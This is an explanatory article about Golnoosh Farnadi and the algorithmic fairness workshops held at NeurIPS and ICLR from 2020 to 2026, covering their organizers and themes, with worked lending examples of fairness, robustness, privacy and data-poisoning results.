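# Golnoosh Farnadi and the algorithmic fairness workshops at machine learning conferences, 2020 to 2026

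## The workshops, their organizers and the ideas they started from

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat people from different groups, and of how to measure and reduce unjustified differences. Since 2020, a changing team of researchers has run six workshops on the subject at major machine learning conferences. The first five were at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), and the sixth was at ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) in April 2026. Golnoosh Farnadi is one of the two people who have been on the team for all six.

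Farnadi is an assistant professor of computer science at McGill University in Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. She also holds a research chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and a visiting post at Google, according to her Mila profile. She founded EQUAL, a lab at Mila and McGill that works on algorithmic fairness and responsible AI.

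Farnadi came to fairness from another field. Her doctorate, which she finished in 2017 at KU Leuven and Ghent University, was about modelling people from their social media. She told Davidson (2021), in *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, that companies then wanted to use her software for hiring, and that this disappointed her enough to change her topic. According to her website, she next spent a year at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and held a fellowship in Montréal from 2018 to 2020 on fairness in sequences of decisions under uncertainty. She then took a post at the business school HEC Montréal, and later one at McGill.

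A conference workshop is a short meeting, usually a day long, that runs alongside a main conference and covers a narrower subject. It has its own speakers and often its own submitted papers. Researchers propose workshops and the conference chooses among the proposals. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, asks the organizers it chooses to coordinate participation and content, publicize the programme in good time and moderate on the day. Selection is partly a matter of taste. According to ICML (2026), its selectors grouped proposals by topic, reread those still under consideration and made the remaining decisions in video calls. They decided case by case whether to admit a second or third edition from the same group or give newcomers a turn. NeurIPS and ICLR may weigh proposals differently, but the organizers of a recurring series have probably had to argue for its place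 more than once.

### Who organized the six editions

| Year | Conference | Subject, alongside fairness | Listed organizers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | NeurIPS | Causality and interpretability | Awa Dieng, Jessica Schrouff, Matt Kusner, Golnoosh Farnadi, Fernando Diaz |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | Causality and robustness | Jessica Schrouff, Awa Dieng, Golnoosh Farnadi, Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, Miriam Rateike |
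| 2022 | NeurIPS | Causality and privacy | Awa Dieng, Miriam Rateike, Golnoosh Farnadi, Ferdinando Fioretto |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Time | Awa Dieng, Miriam Rateike, Golnoosh Farnadi, Ferdinando Fioretto, Jessica Schrouff |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Metrics and evaluation | Awa Dieng, Miriam Rateike, Jamelle Watson-Daniels, Golnoosh Farnadi, Ferdinando Fioretto |
| 2026 | ICLR | Alignment procedures and agentic systems | Returning: Awa Dieng, Golnoosh Farnadi, Miriam Rateike, Jessica Schrouff, Jamelle Watson-Daniels. New: Prakhar Ganesh, Sanmi Koyejo, Zeyu Tang |

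Twelve people appear in the table. Only Farnadi and Awa Dieng, a Google researcher who also had a Mila affiliation in 2022, are in every row. The conference page for *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability* by Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues lists the five founding organizers. Of these, Fernando Diaz appears in the table only once. Miriam Rateike joined a year later, with *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness* by Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues, and has been on every list since. Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, whose first name was listed that year as Mark, was an organizer only for that workshop.

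Ferdinando Fioretto, whose research combines privacy and fairness, joined the organizers for the 2022 edition on privacy and helped organize two more. Jessica Schrouff is listed as an organizer of four of the six workshops. She returned in 2023 for *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time* (Dieng, Rateike and colleagues), is not on the 2024 list in Dieng (2024), in *[NeurIPS 2024 workshop] Call for Papers for the Algorithmic Fairness*, and returned again in 2026 for *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues). The 2024 workshop was the fifth, according to the NeurIPS abstract for *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*. There was no workshop in 2025, and the 2026 workshop at ICLR was the sixth.

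Sources differ on who organized the 2022 workshop. Dieng (2022), in *[NeurIPS 2022 Workshop] Call for Papers*, named four organizers in August. The proceedings have six editors, those four plus Matt Kusner and Schrouff. All six write as "AFCP organizers" in their introduction (Dieng, Rateike and colleagues, 2023, in *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy (AFCP) 2022*). Kusner and Schrouff may have joined after the call went out, or they may have helped from the start without being listed. The table lists only the four organizers named in the call.

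The lists of organizers don't show who thought of a theme, wrote the proposal, chased the reviewers or only lent their name. The order of names is little help, because last place goes to the most senior person in some parts of computer science and means nothing in others. Farnadi is third or later on every organizers' list. She is last among the editors of both the 2021 proceedings, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Robustness workshop* (Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues, 2021), and the 2024 proceedings, *Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation (AFME) 2024* (Rateike, Dieng and colleagues, 2025).

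Most of the available evidence of who did which job concerns Dieng. She sent the 2022 and 2024 calls. For 2026, Tang (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, sent one in January, and Dieng (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, sent another in February with a later deadline. Dieng also gave the opening remarks in 2020, according to the schedule in NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability* (2020), and again in 2021, when Rateike closed the day. Emails and opening remarks are too little evidence to rank the organizers.

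There seems to be no public account of how the organizers divided the work. The 2022 editors thank their reviewers by name but do not say which of the six did what, and neither does Farnadi's site. The press coverage she has collected in *Interviews & Media* is about her research and awards. New America's biography, *Golnoosh Farnadi*, correctly credits her with organizing the NeurIPS workshops of 2020 to 2022, but it does not mention the rest of the team or describe her share of the work. Farnadi does not appear to have organized a fairness workshop at ICML, since all six editions in the series were held elsewhere, five at NeurIPS and one at ICLR.

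### The summer school and the tutorial

Before the first workshop, Farnadi helped to organize a summer school in Montréal on bias and discrimination in AI. It was run by Mila and IVADO, a local institute that was then funding her fellowship. The event page from IVADO (2019) gives the dates as 3 to 6 June 2019. A New America biography gives the year as 2018, but it was written years afterwards, and the host's dated page is better evidence. That page lists four organizers: Farnadi, an ethics researcher, a diversity coordinator and a training coordinator.

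Some of what Farnadi did at the school is documented, unlike her part in the workshops. The timetable lists her as teaching a 40-minute session called "Fairness definitions" on the second day and moderating all of the third, a technical day with sessions on practical obstacles and on learning under fairness constraints (IVADO, 2019). The school was much broader than these sessions, and its speakers included a human rights lawyer and a staff attorney who represented people held before trial. Fernando Diaz, then at Microsoft Research in Montréal, spoke on the last day and later became one of the five organizers of the 2020 workshop.

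The tutorial took place on 5 December 2022, at the same conference as that year's workshop and two days after it. Farnadi gave it with Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft Research and Elliot Creager of the University of Toronto. According to their slides, *Algorithmic Fairness* by Farnadi, Liao and Creager (2022), Farnadi taught the fairness overview and the part on privacy, Creager taught robustness, and Liao taught explainability. The first three workshops had paired fairness with the other three topics, one each year.

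### The basic ideas, worked through on a lender

The tutorial used loan approval as its running example. Mila's *Making AI fairer*, a profile of Farnadi, points out that women and people of colour have historically had lower approval rates for bank loans, so a model trained on past decisions may repeat or even amplify the pattern.

Suppose a lender gets 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Sex is a *sensitive attribute* here, a trait on which the decision should not unjustly depend. The simplest check compares the two approval rates:

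P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman) = 60/100 − 40/100 = 0.20

This number is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Definitions that compare rates between groups make up *statistical fairness*. They appeal mainly because they require only a table of decisions.

Fairness measures can conflict, however. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan, and that the lender approves exactly those people. The lender satisfies *equal opportunity*, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, but the demographic parity gap is still 0.20. To close the gap at 50 approvals each, the lender would have to turn away 10 men who would have repaid and lend to 10 women who would not. Farnadi and colleagues state that only one of three measures can hold: demographic parity, equal opportunity,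 or equalized odds, which also compares approval rates among people who would not repay. That claim is too strong, because equalized odds includes equal opportunity and this lender satisfies both. Even so, someone has to choose which rates should match, because the data cannot determine that.

A rate also does not show why any one person was turned down. Researchers who use *causal fairness* start from that question and judge a decision by how the sensitive attribute influences it in a model of cause and effect. The best-known version is *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. Kusner, one of the 2020 organizers, introduced it in 2017 with Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva.

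To apply it to the lender, suppose the rule is to approve anyone who earns at least $50,000, and take a woman who earns $45,000. The lender refuses her. Suppose also that, in the causal model, pay discrimination takes $8,000 a year from women in her line of work. The test has three steps:

1. From her actual income and sex, work out the background facts about her that do not depend on her sex, such as skill and experience. In this model they would bring in $53,000 without the discrimination.
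2. Change her sex in the model and leave those background facts alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream. Her income becomes $53,000, and the lender approves her.

The decision changed, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. The lender never looked at her sex, so deleting that column from the data would not change the decision. The rule would pass the test if the lender added the $8,000 back before applying the threshold. If men who apply to this lender earn more for a reason that sex does not cause, every decision can pass the test even though the approval rates differ by 0.20.

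Nobody observes the $8,000 figure directly, yet the verdict depends on it. If the true figure were $3,000, the same woman would have earned $48,000 as a man and still been refused, so her case would pass. The tutorial slides describe the mechanisms behind causal definitions as "almost never observed", and the abstract in NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy* names two assumptions on which the methods rely heavily. Ignorability is roughly the assumption that no hidden common cause is distorting the comparison. Faithfulness is the assumption that things that look unrelated in the data really are unconnected in the model, rather than joined by effects that happen to cancel. An analyst who doubts either assumption has reason to doubt the verdict. Causal fairness therefore gets closer to what people mean by discrimination, but it depends on assumptions that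 are hard to check.

*Robustness* means that a model keeps working when someone alters its inputs or training data, or when its setting changes. In the lender's case, an applicant might flip the decision by slightly changing one line on the form, or a dishonest broker might add forged repayment records to the training data. A change of setting is usually the result of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

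Distribution shift can make a fair model unfair even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the lender has adjusted its rule so that it approves 50 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women. Then a large local employer of women closes. The same rule now approves 50 of every 100 men but only 35 of every 100 women, so the gap in approval rates has grown from zero to 0.15.

Makar and D'Amour (2022) write in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that fairness and robustness to distribution shift became goals of machine learning independently, and that the connection between them is often unclear in practice. They studied that connection in "anti-causal" tasks, where the thing to predict helps to produce the input. For example, a disease affects how an X-ray looks, and so does the patient's sex. A classifier might use traces of sex as a shortcut to predict the disease. The shortcut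 then fails when the mix of patients changes, which is a robustness problem, and it is likely to fail one sex more than the other, which is a fairness problem.

The tutorial's argument for studying these properties together was that they can help or hinder each other. Farnadi illustrated this with privacy. *Differential privacy* guarantees that the output of a computation barely changes when one person's data is added or removed. Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar decisions, has much the same form, since both limit how much the output may change when the input changes a little. The slides cite work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showing that individual fairness generalizes differential privacy, and on that view the two goals are aligned.

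Privacy and fairness can conflict during training. The usual method for training a private model limits how much any one example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise. The slides cite experiments on vision and language tasks in which this method reduced accuracy disproportionately for minority groups, and the size of the group mattered a good deal. One plausible reason is that a model that already fits the majority needs larger corrections from the minority's examples, and the limit shrinks large corrections. Training for fairness, in turn, made it easier for an attacker to work out whose records were in the training data. The extra leakage mostly affected the disadvantaged group that the fairness training was meant to help, and it was greater when the data was more biased.

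A lender that closed its approval gap one year and fixed the privacy of its records the next could therefore reopen the gap. This is a good reason to study fairness and privacy together, and the evidence for it is fairly concrete. The tutorial did not claim that technical work on all four properties would make lending fair. Its opening slides describe algorithmic discrimination as a problem that computer scientists cannot solve alone, and list journalism, auditing, policy making and community organizing as other approaches.

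## What the NeurIPS workshops asked and how they were run

The five NeurIPS workshops were all about fairness, but each year the organizers paired it with a different theme. They had a reason to, because NeurIPS chose workshops partly on how a proposal differed from earlier ones. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) warned that recurring series sometimes relied too heavily on past success. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023) encouraged such series to bring "some freshness" in contents or organizers. Competition was also strong, and NeurIPS (2024) accepted 56 of 204 proposals. A new theme therefore doesn't mean that the organizers had finished with the old one. Causality, for example, was no longer in the title after 2022 but stayed on the programme.

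### 2020: interpretability

The first workshop grew out of dissatisfaction with early statistical measures of fairness, which Dieng and colleagues called an important first step that ran into immediate challenges. They proposed two ways forward, causality and interpretability. Causality was a "model-first approach", in which the analyst models cause and effect and then asks the fairness question within that model. Interpretability, the study of how to make models understandable to people, was "user-first". In the lender example from the previous section, a causal analyst would ask whether pay discrimination had lowered a woman's income. An interpretability tool would show her that income decided her case, which she could then dispute. The organizers thought interpretability could sometimes be more actionable.

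The organizers asked what causal definitions of fairness add to statistical ones, which interpretability tools help to detect bias, and how causal methods could make fairness algorithms "more robust" in practice. The last question was repeated almost word for word the next year. Ricardo Silva, Hoda Heidari, Jon Kleinberg and Lily Hu gave invited talks, and attendees could join hour-long online sessions with Silva, with Heidari or on fairness in health.

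### 2021: robustness

By 2021 the organizers had become more doubtful about causality. Schrouff and colleagues still described it as a powerful tool, but they noted questions about whether causal methods were usable in practice and whether a causal framing suited the study of discrimination at all. They saw promise in robustness research and drew two links between robustness and fairness.

The first link is between individual fairness (similar decisions for similar people) and local robustness. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability that the lender approves applicant *x*, and *d*(*x*, *x′*) for the distance between two applicants. The requirement is then

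|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*) for every pair of applicants,

where *L* is a constant that limits how fast the decision may change. Local robustness concerns one input at a time. A model is robust at *x* if no change smaller than some *ε* can move its output by more than some *δ*:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *δ* whenever *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*.

A model that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second, with *δ* = *Lε*, if both use the same distance. If distance is the difference in income and *L* is 0.02 per $1,000, two applicants whose incomes differ by $2,000 can differ by at most 0.04 in their chance of approval. An applicant who overstates her income by $2,000 can therefore raise her chance of approval by at most 0.04.

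Fairness and robustness researchers tend to measure distance differently. A fairness researcher may put a man and a woman with identical finances at distance zero, so that they must get the same decision. A robustness researcher usually measures how much the input has changed, and changing the entry for sex may count as a large change. A model can therefore be provably robust to small errors in income and still treat the two applicants differently. Robustness methods help with individual fairness only after someone has decided which people count as similar, which is the hard part of individual fairness.

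The organizers also asked whether fairness guarantees hold when the data change (distribution shift), as happened when the closure of a large local employer of women reopened the lender's approval gap. They also asked how attackers could target fairness by tampering with training data, which is called *poisoning*.

Poisoning can make an unfair rule look fair. Suppose the lender's genuine records contain 60 men and 30 women who repaid, and its rule would approve 45 of the men (75%) and 20 of the women (67%). Someone adds ten forged records of women who repaid, all of whom the rule would approve. The approval rate for women in the file is now 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the lender concludes that it has achieved equal opportunity. The real gap is still eight percentage points. If the genuine records had included 300 women with the same approval rate, ten forgeries would have raised it by only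 about one point. Small groups are the easiest to misrepresent, and they are often the groups that a fairness rule is meant to protect.

The online programme ran for eleven and a half hours and brought together researchers on causality and robustness. Silvia Chiappa spoke about path-specific effects, an approach that separates the routes by which a sensitive attribute influences a decision. For instance, an analyst might object to the effect of sex through pay discrimination but accept its effect through the size of loan that people ask for. Elias Bareinboim also spoke on causality and fairness. Isabel Valera was more critical, arguing in the abstract of her talk, *Causality and fairness in ML* (2021), that existing methods need strong assumptions that "hinder their practical application". She proposed relaxing some of those assumptions with probabilistic machine learning.

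Aditi Raghunathan approached fairness from robustness research. Her NeurIPS abstract, *Lessons from robust machine learning*, links the two because both concern how a model performs on data distributed differently from its usual test data. This is less obvious for fairness. Suppose a model is right for 95% of men and 65% of women, and women are a tenth of the data. Its overall accuracy of 92% looks good, but testing it on women alone is in effect testing it on a different distribution, where its accuracy is only 65%. Raghunathan's lesson was that more data, bigger models and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) often fail in such cases, although they improve ordinary test results. Fairness researchers therefore have reason to doubt that scale will close the gap.

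Two other invited speakers did work that spanned the fields. Chunara, in *Generalizability, robustness and fairness in machine learning risk prediction models*, described a method that improves predictions for under-represented groups by using information that holds across groups, and a fairness method that accounts for structural causes of disparities. Himabindu Lakkaraju spoke on making model explanations reliable and robust.

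More of the invited talks were about causality than robustness, but the call did attract contributed work on robustness, its new theme. Of the sixteen contributed papers on the schedule, six mention robustness, distribution shift, corrupted data or adversarial attacks in their titles, and three mention causal or counterfactual methods. It is harder to tell whether researchers on the two topics talked to each other. There were roundtables and two poster sessions, but Raghunathan spoke near the end of the day and was not on the panel that followed.

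### 2022: privacy, and how an edition ran

Fairness methods usually need data on each person's sensitive attribute, but often this data can't be collected. The abstract NeurIPS published for the 2022 workshop cites privacy laws and ethical concerns as reasons. Some researchers had begun to train and test fair models without it, but mostly for statistical definitions of fairness. The organizers asked whether causal definitions are compatible with privacy constraints, and how to build a fair model when the sensitive data is missing or encrypted.

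This edition has the fullest public record. NeurIPS promised proposers an answer by 3 July, and Dieng sent the call on 3 August. She later moved the final deadline from 22 to 26 September. NeurIPS required all decisions by 20 October, so the reviewers had a little over three weeks.

Dieng and colleagues report accepting 23 of 36 viable paper submissions (64%) and 11 of 15 one-page abstracts. They give the acceptance rate for abstracts as 68%, but 11 of 15 is 73%. Each submission got at least three reviews, for a total of at least 153. The editors thank nine meta-reviewers and 65 reviewers (probably 64, since one name appears twice). That is two or three reviews per person, within the limit of three papers that Sedghi and colleagues recommended.

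Ten of the accepted papers were on fairness and privacy, six used causal methods, and seven covered applications, metrics or ways to reduce unfairness. As in 2021, the new theme drew more papers than causality. The reviewers included Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, an organizer the year before, and Anshuman Chhabra and Debashis Ghosh, who both had papers in the 2021 programme.

The workshop took place in New Orleans on 3 December, with a virtual morning session for people elsewhere. It included four invited talks, six short talks by authors, a poster session and a panel that included Jake Goldenfein of Melbourne Law School. At the roundtables, fifteen invited researchers of mixed seniority led discussions with attendees on causality, privacy, ethics and interpretability. More than 100 researchers took part in the roundtables. This is the best available figure for the workshop's audience, but it is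 not broken down by field.

In the privacy discussions, participants worried that differential privacy can harm under-represented groups, and asked what synthetic data could contribute to fairness analysis. They also wanted better explanations of *epsilon*, the number that sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, since a given value means little to a hospital or a bank without context. Participants at the ethics tables asked what ethical conclusions to draw from proofs that fairness measures conflict.

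### Can anyone intervene on race?

The discussions in 2022 also returned to an objection to causal fairness as a whole. Many statisticians count something as a cause only if someone could, at least in principle, change it. A drug, for example, causes recovery if giving it makes recovery more likely. Nobody can change a person's race, but the test for counterfactual fairness requires changing it in the model. If no possible intervention corresponds to that change, it is unclear what the result means.

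A related difficulty is that causal models often treat race as *exogenous*, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. Everything else about the person is then either affected by race or independent of it. Critics reply that race partly consists of things like where people live and how others treat them. On that view, the model cannot change a person's race while holding everything else about them fixed, because race is not a separate trait. The 2022 editors cite work by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who makes this kind of argument about discrimination law.

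Silva offered one possible reply in his talk at the 2020 workshop. He proposed modelling interventions on decisions, and asking how the sensitive attribute interacts with those decisions to produce unfair outcomes. For example, a lender can change who gets a loan. It could even offer some loans at random and find, say, that a loan raises men's later income by $5,000 and women's by $3,000. The lender can learn this without anyone's sex having to change. The reply works well for questions about what to do next. But Silva also wanted the decisions to respect measures of counterfactual fairness, and the objection still applies whenever those measures compare a woman with herself as a man.

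Another common reply is that researchers can change what a decision-maker *perceives*. For example, they have long sent employers matching job applications under names that suggest different races. This gives the counterfactual a clear meaning, but only for discrimination at the moment of decision. It would miss the pay discrimination that lowered an applicant's income before she applied for a loan.

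Joshua Loftus, a panellist in 2022, has defended the causal approach on different grounds. In *Fair algorithms, causality, and measurement*, he accepts that it uses strong assumptions but counts this as an advantage, because the assumptions are then visible and open to refutation. An earlier paper he wrote with Russell, Kusner and Silva, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), went further and argued that any approach that aims at fairness needs causality. The first argument seems to answer a different complaint. A critic can check whether discrimination costs women $8,000 a year, but no data will show what one particular woman would have earned as a man. The second argument has more force, since a gap in approval rates doesn't show what caused it. That is a reason to want a causal account, but it doesn't establish that the account must include changing someone's race.

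The editors left the objection unresolved and asked, in light of it, "what can causality really bring to the work on fairness?" They also asked whether researchers should accept only causes that someone can manipulate. Dropping that restriction would remove the first form of the objection but leave the problem of what race consists of. Participants also discussed *identifiability*, which is whether any amount of data could determine the answer to a counterfactual question, and what to do when the people affected disagree about the causal model. The editors sensibly advised checking the model with those people, but did not say whose version to use.

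### 2023: time

The conference page for the 2023 workshop has a blank abstract, so the organizers' aims must be inferred from the programme. The workshop's title, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time*, refers to a known weakness in the field. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), most fairness methods assume a constant environment and judge a decision from a single snapshot. *Long-term fairness* instead concerns repeated decisions that change the people and data that later decisions depend on.

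To close its gap at 50 approvals each, the lender had to lend to ten women who would not repay. Suppose those ten default and their credit records suffer. If the lender applies the same rule next year and nothing else has changed, it will approve 50 men and 40 women, even though the snapshot from the first year showed no gap. The effect could also go the other way, because borrowers who repay build better records. An analyst therefore needs a model of how the loans affect people.

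In their short talk, *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, Zezulka and Genin asked what will happen to inequality after a predictive algorithm is deployed. Such an algorithm is *performative* when its use shifts social outcomes away from those in its training data. They pointed out that fear of such effects motivates much fairness research, yet the standard methods are retrospective and poorly suited to predicting them. The organizers may have framed the workshop's theme differently.

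The programme covered more than its title suggested. Zhang's invited talk, *At the Intersection of Algorithmic Fairness and Causal Representation Learning*, was about fairness and methods for finding causal variables in raw data. The panellists were Kun Zhang, Ioana Baldini, Baobao Zhang, Tom Goldstein and Yacine Jernite, according to NeurIPS's *Panel* (2023).

### 2024: metrics and evaluation

In 2024 the organizers returned to how to measure fairness, because the systems had changed. Researchers had designed most fairness metrics for models that classify or predict. For example, a lender's model classifies each application as approved or rejected, so an analyst can calculate an approval rate. But a large language model produces text, and a page of advice has no obvious equivalent of an approval rate.

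According to the abstract that NeurIPS published, a model's preference for particular tokens, the pieces of text it processes, can also distort a test for bias. Suppose a test offers a stereotyped answer labelled A and a neutral answer labelled B. A model will look prejudiced if it tends to pick A and fair if it tends to pick B, regardless of what it has learned about people.

The organizers gave two more reasons to reopen the subject: critics had argued that existing definitions carry the values of particular cultures and ignore the setting in which people use a system, and new regulation was creating demands that the metrics might not meet. The organizers asked how to evaluate bias systematically in large generative models, and whether existing metrics comply with recent rules. Dieng's call also listed "Red-teaming, alignment, safety" as its last topic (red-teaming means attacking a system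 to find its faults). Her 2022 call had no similar topic. NeurIPS's *Roundtable Discussions* (2024) confirms that the organizers kept the roundtables.

### The published papers and the rules on conflicts of interest

The proceedings are the easiest part of the workshops to find, but they are a poor measure of reach. In 2022 the editors considered 14 accepted papers for publication, and authors chose to publish only four. PMLR's *Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy* therefore contains about a sixth of the 23 papers presented. This is no sign that the other 19 were weak, because authors often keep workshop papers out of formal proceedings so that they can submit a fuller version to a conference or journal.

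The 2021 volume, edited by Schrouff and colleagues, also has four contributed papers. None of the eight papers in these two volumes is by an organizer of that year's workshop. As of September 2024, the bibliography site dblp showed no volume for 2020 or 2023 under *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time Workshop (AFT)*.

The 2024 volume has eight contributed papers, and Farnadi is a co-author of three, according to PMLR's *Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation*. Those three cover comparing bias-reduction methods, false statements by language models in different languages, and fairness in models trained across many users' devices. If authors in 2024 were as reluctant to publish in the proceedings as those in 2022, her papers could have been a much smaller share of the workshop than of the volume.

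NeurIPS (2021) barred organizers from giving talks at their own workshops, apart from a brief introduction, but allowed them to moderate panels. Proposers had to explain how they would handle conflicts of interest, and at a minimum, organizers could not help assess submissions from anyone at their own organization. The rules were the same in 2022 and 2023, and probably in 2024. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025) sets out the same rules.

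The rules did not stop organizers from co-authoring submissions. Farnadi's three papers were allowed as long as she and any colleagues from her institutions stayed out of the decisions on them, and nothing in the public record suggests that they didn't. The same applies to Rateike in 2023, when, according to Saarland University, the organizers selected a paper she co-wrote as one of four contributed talks. Either of her two co-authors could have presented it.

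NeurIPS also expected a recurring series to include new organizers, and several of this one's had first taken part as authors. Dieng and colleagues included papers by Jamelle Watson-Daniels and Zeyu Tang in the 2023 programme. Watson-Daniels became an organizer in 2024 and Tang in 2026. Prakhar Ganesh, who wrote one of the 2024 papers with Farnadi, also became an organizer in 2026. The workshops were evidently good at keeping people who already worked on fairness, though that is easier than attracting people who did not.

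## What papers from the workshops found about fairness and robustness

At the 2021 workshop, Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert gave a talk on a problem much like that of the lender's forged repayment records. Earlier experiments had shown that attackers could undermine particular methods of training fair models. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, in the worst case, no training method can resist such attacks.

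### Learning from corrupted data

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021), the journal version of the talk, Konstantinov and Lampert set up the proof with a learner and an adversary. Each training record is marked at random with probability *α*, which is below one half. The adversary may replace only the marked records, but with anything it likes. It knows the clean data, the true population and the learning method, while the learner sees only the corrupted data.

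Write *P*₀ for the smaller group's share of the population and *P*₁ for the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert constructed a set of candidate rules for which every learning method can fail. For any method there is a population and an adversary such that, with probability at least one half, the method picks a rule that is worse than another candidate by at least these amounts:

extra error ≥ min{ *α*/(1 − *α*), 2*P*₀*P*₁ }

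extra demographic parity gap ≥ min{ *α*/(2*P*₀*P*₁(1 − *α*)), 1 }

Neither formula contains the number of records, so collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help.

The proof uses two populations that differ only in two rare kinds of application. In one population, women who repay submit the first kind and men who default submit the second. In the other, it is the reverse. The learner has two candidate rules, one suited to each population. The adversary forges records of the opposite sort until the data looks the same whichever population it came from. The learner then can't tell which population it is dealing with, so whatever it does will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

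Suppose a lender has 10,000 records and *α* is 1%, so the adversary controls about 100 of them. The bound then depends on how many of the applicants are women:

| Women's share of applicants | Women's records | 100 corrupted records, relative to women's records | Extra gap, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 2% | 200 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 0.51 |

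For the second row, the calculation is 0.0101 / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.056. The third column shows why the pattern occurs. Small groups are the easiest to swamp, as with the lender's forged repayment records. The guaranteed extra error is only about one percentage point in every row, so the damage to fairness can be much larger than the damage to accuracy.

The relevant group is even smaller for equal opportunity, because only women who would repay count. If women are 10% of applicants and half of them would repay, the bound rises from 0.06 to 0.10.

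Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that an adversary can sometimes harm fairness without reducing accuracy, so a lender that checked only accuracy would miss the harm. In these cases, the learner returns the most accurate rule available, but that rule's demographic parity gap is larger than necessary by at least *α*/(2*P*₀), or 0.05 in the second row.

However, the construction is artificial. With women at 10%, even the better of the two rules has a gap of 0.94, and the adversary only raises it to 1. If the lender could also approve everyone, that rule would be perfectly fair and no forgery could change that, though it would soon bankrupt the lender. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not predict what 100 forgeries would do to a real lender.

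Konstantinov and Lampert also gave learning methods that, with enough data, do no worse than a constant multiple of these limits. The methods work for any set of rules that is not too complicated, meaning one with finite VC dimension. The ratio of corrupted data to the size of the smaller group is therefore a reasonable guide to the worst case. Konstantinov and Lampert concluded that people who train fair models need strict data collection, and that researchers should study other kinds of corruption. By contrast, some earlier work had found that fairness constraints can undo certain specific biases in data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) studies this kind of recovery and cites the workshop paper.

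### How far a fairness guarantee can slip

Data can also be accurate when collected but later go out of date. A poster by Reilly Raab, Yatong Chen and Yang Liu at the 2021 workshop was about how much fairness a rule can lose when the population changes. Chen, Raab and colleagues gave the theory at length in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022). The poster had nearly the same title, and its three authors are among the paper's four, so the two are very probably from the same project.

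Chen and colleagues keep the rule fixed and assume a known limit on how far each group's data will shift. They bound the worst gap that any shift within that limit could produce, so they don't need to model why the population changes. But the bound is reliable only if the limit is right, and a lender would have to choose the limit without knowing, for example, that a local employer was about to close.

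The bound takes different forms for different kinds of shift. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of applications changes but applications that look alike are still equally likely to end in repayment. Let *β* be a group's old approval rate. Let *ω*(*x*) be the share of the group's applications that look like *x* after the change, divided by their share before it. For two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of √( *β*(1 − *β*) · Var(*ω*) ).

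The closure of the women's employer, which cut their approval rate from 50% to 35%, is a simple example. Suppose applications from women come in only two kinds, one that the lender approves and one that it refuses. Then *ω* is 35/50, or 0.7, for the first kind and 65/50, or 1.3, for the second. The variance is 0.09, and √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.15. Men add zero because nothing has changed for them, so the bound is 0.15, equal to the gap that opened up.

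The bound is looser when applications also shift within the approved or refused group, because those shifts increase the variance without changing any decisions.

*Label shift* is the other case. Here the share of people who would repay changes, but those who would repay still send in the same sorts of application as before, and so do those who would not. Equal opportunity then survives automatically. The demographic parity gap can grow, by at most

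the sum over both groups of *B* · |*β*⁺ − *β*⁻|,

where *B* is the largest change in the share who would repay, *β*⁺ is the approval rate among people who would repay and *β*⁻ is the rate among those who would not.

Suppose the lender approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, and half of each sex would repay. It then approves 50% of both. If the share of women who would repay falls to 40%, their approval rate falls to 44%, and the gap of 0.06 again equals the bound, 0.10 × 0.60. If the men's share also falls to 40%, the bound doubles to 0.12, but the real gap is zero because both approval rates are now 44%. The formula does not account for the direction of the shifts, and Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared it with a simulated population.

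More accurate rules are more vulnerable to developing a fairness gap under label shift. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would have *β*⁺ equal to *β*⁻ and would never develop such a gap. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the ability to guarantee fairness in a new setting.

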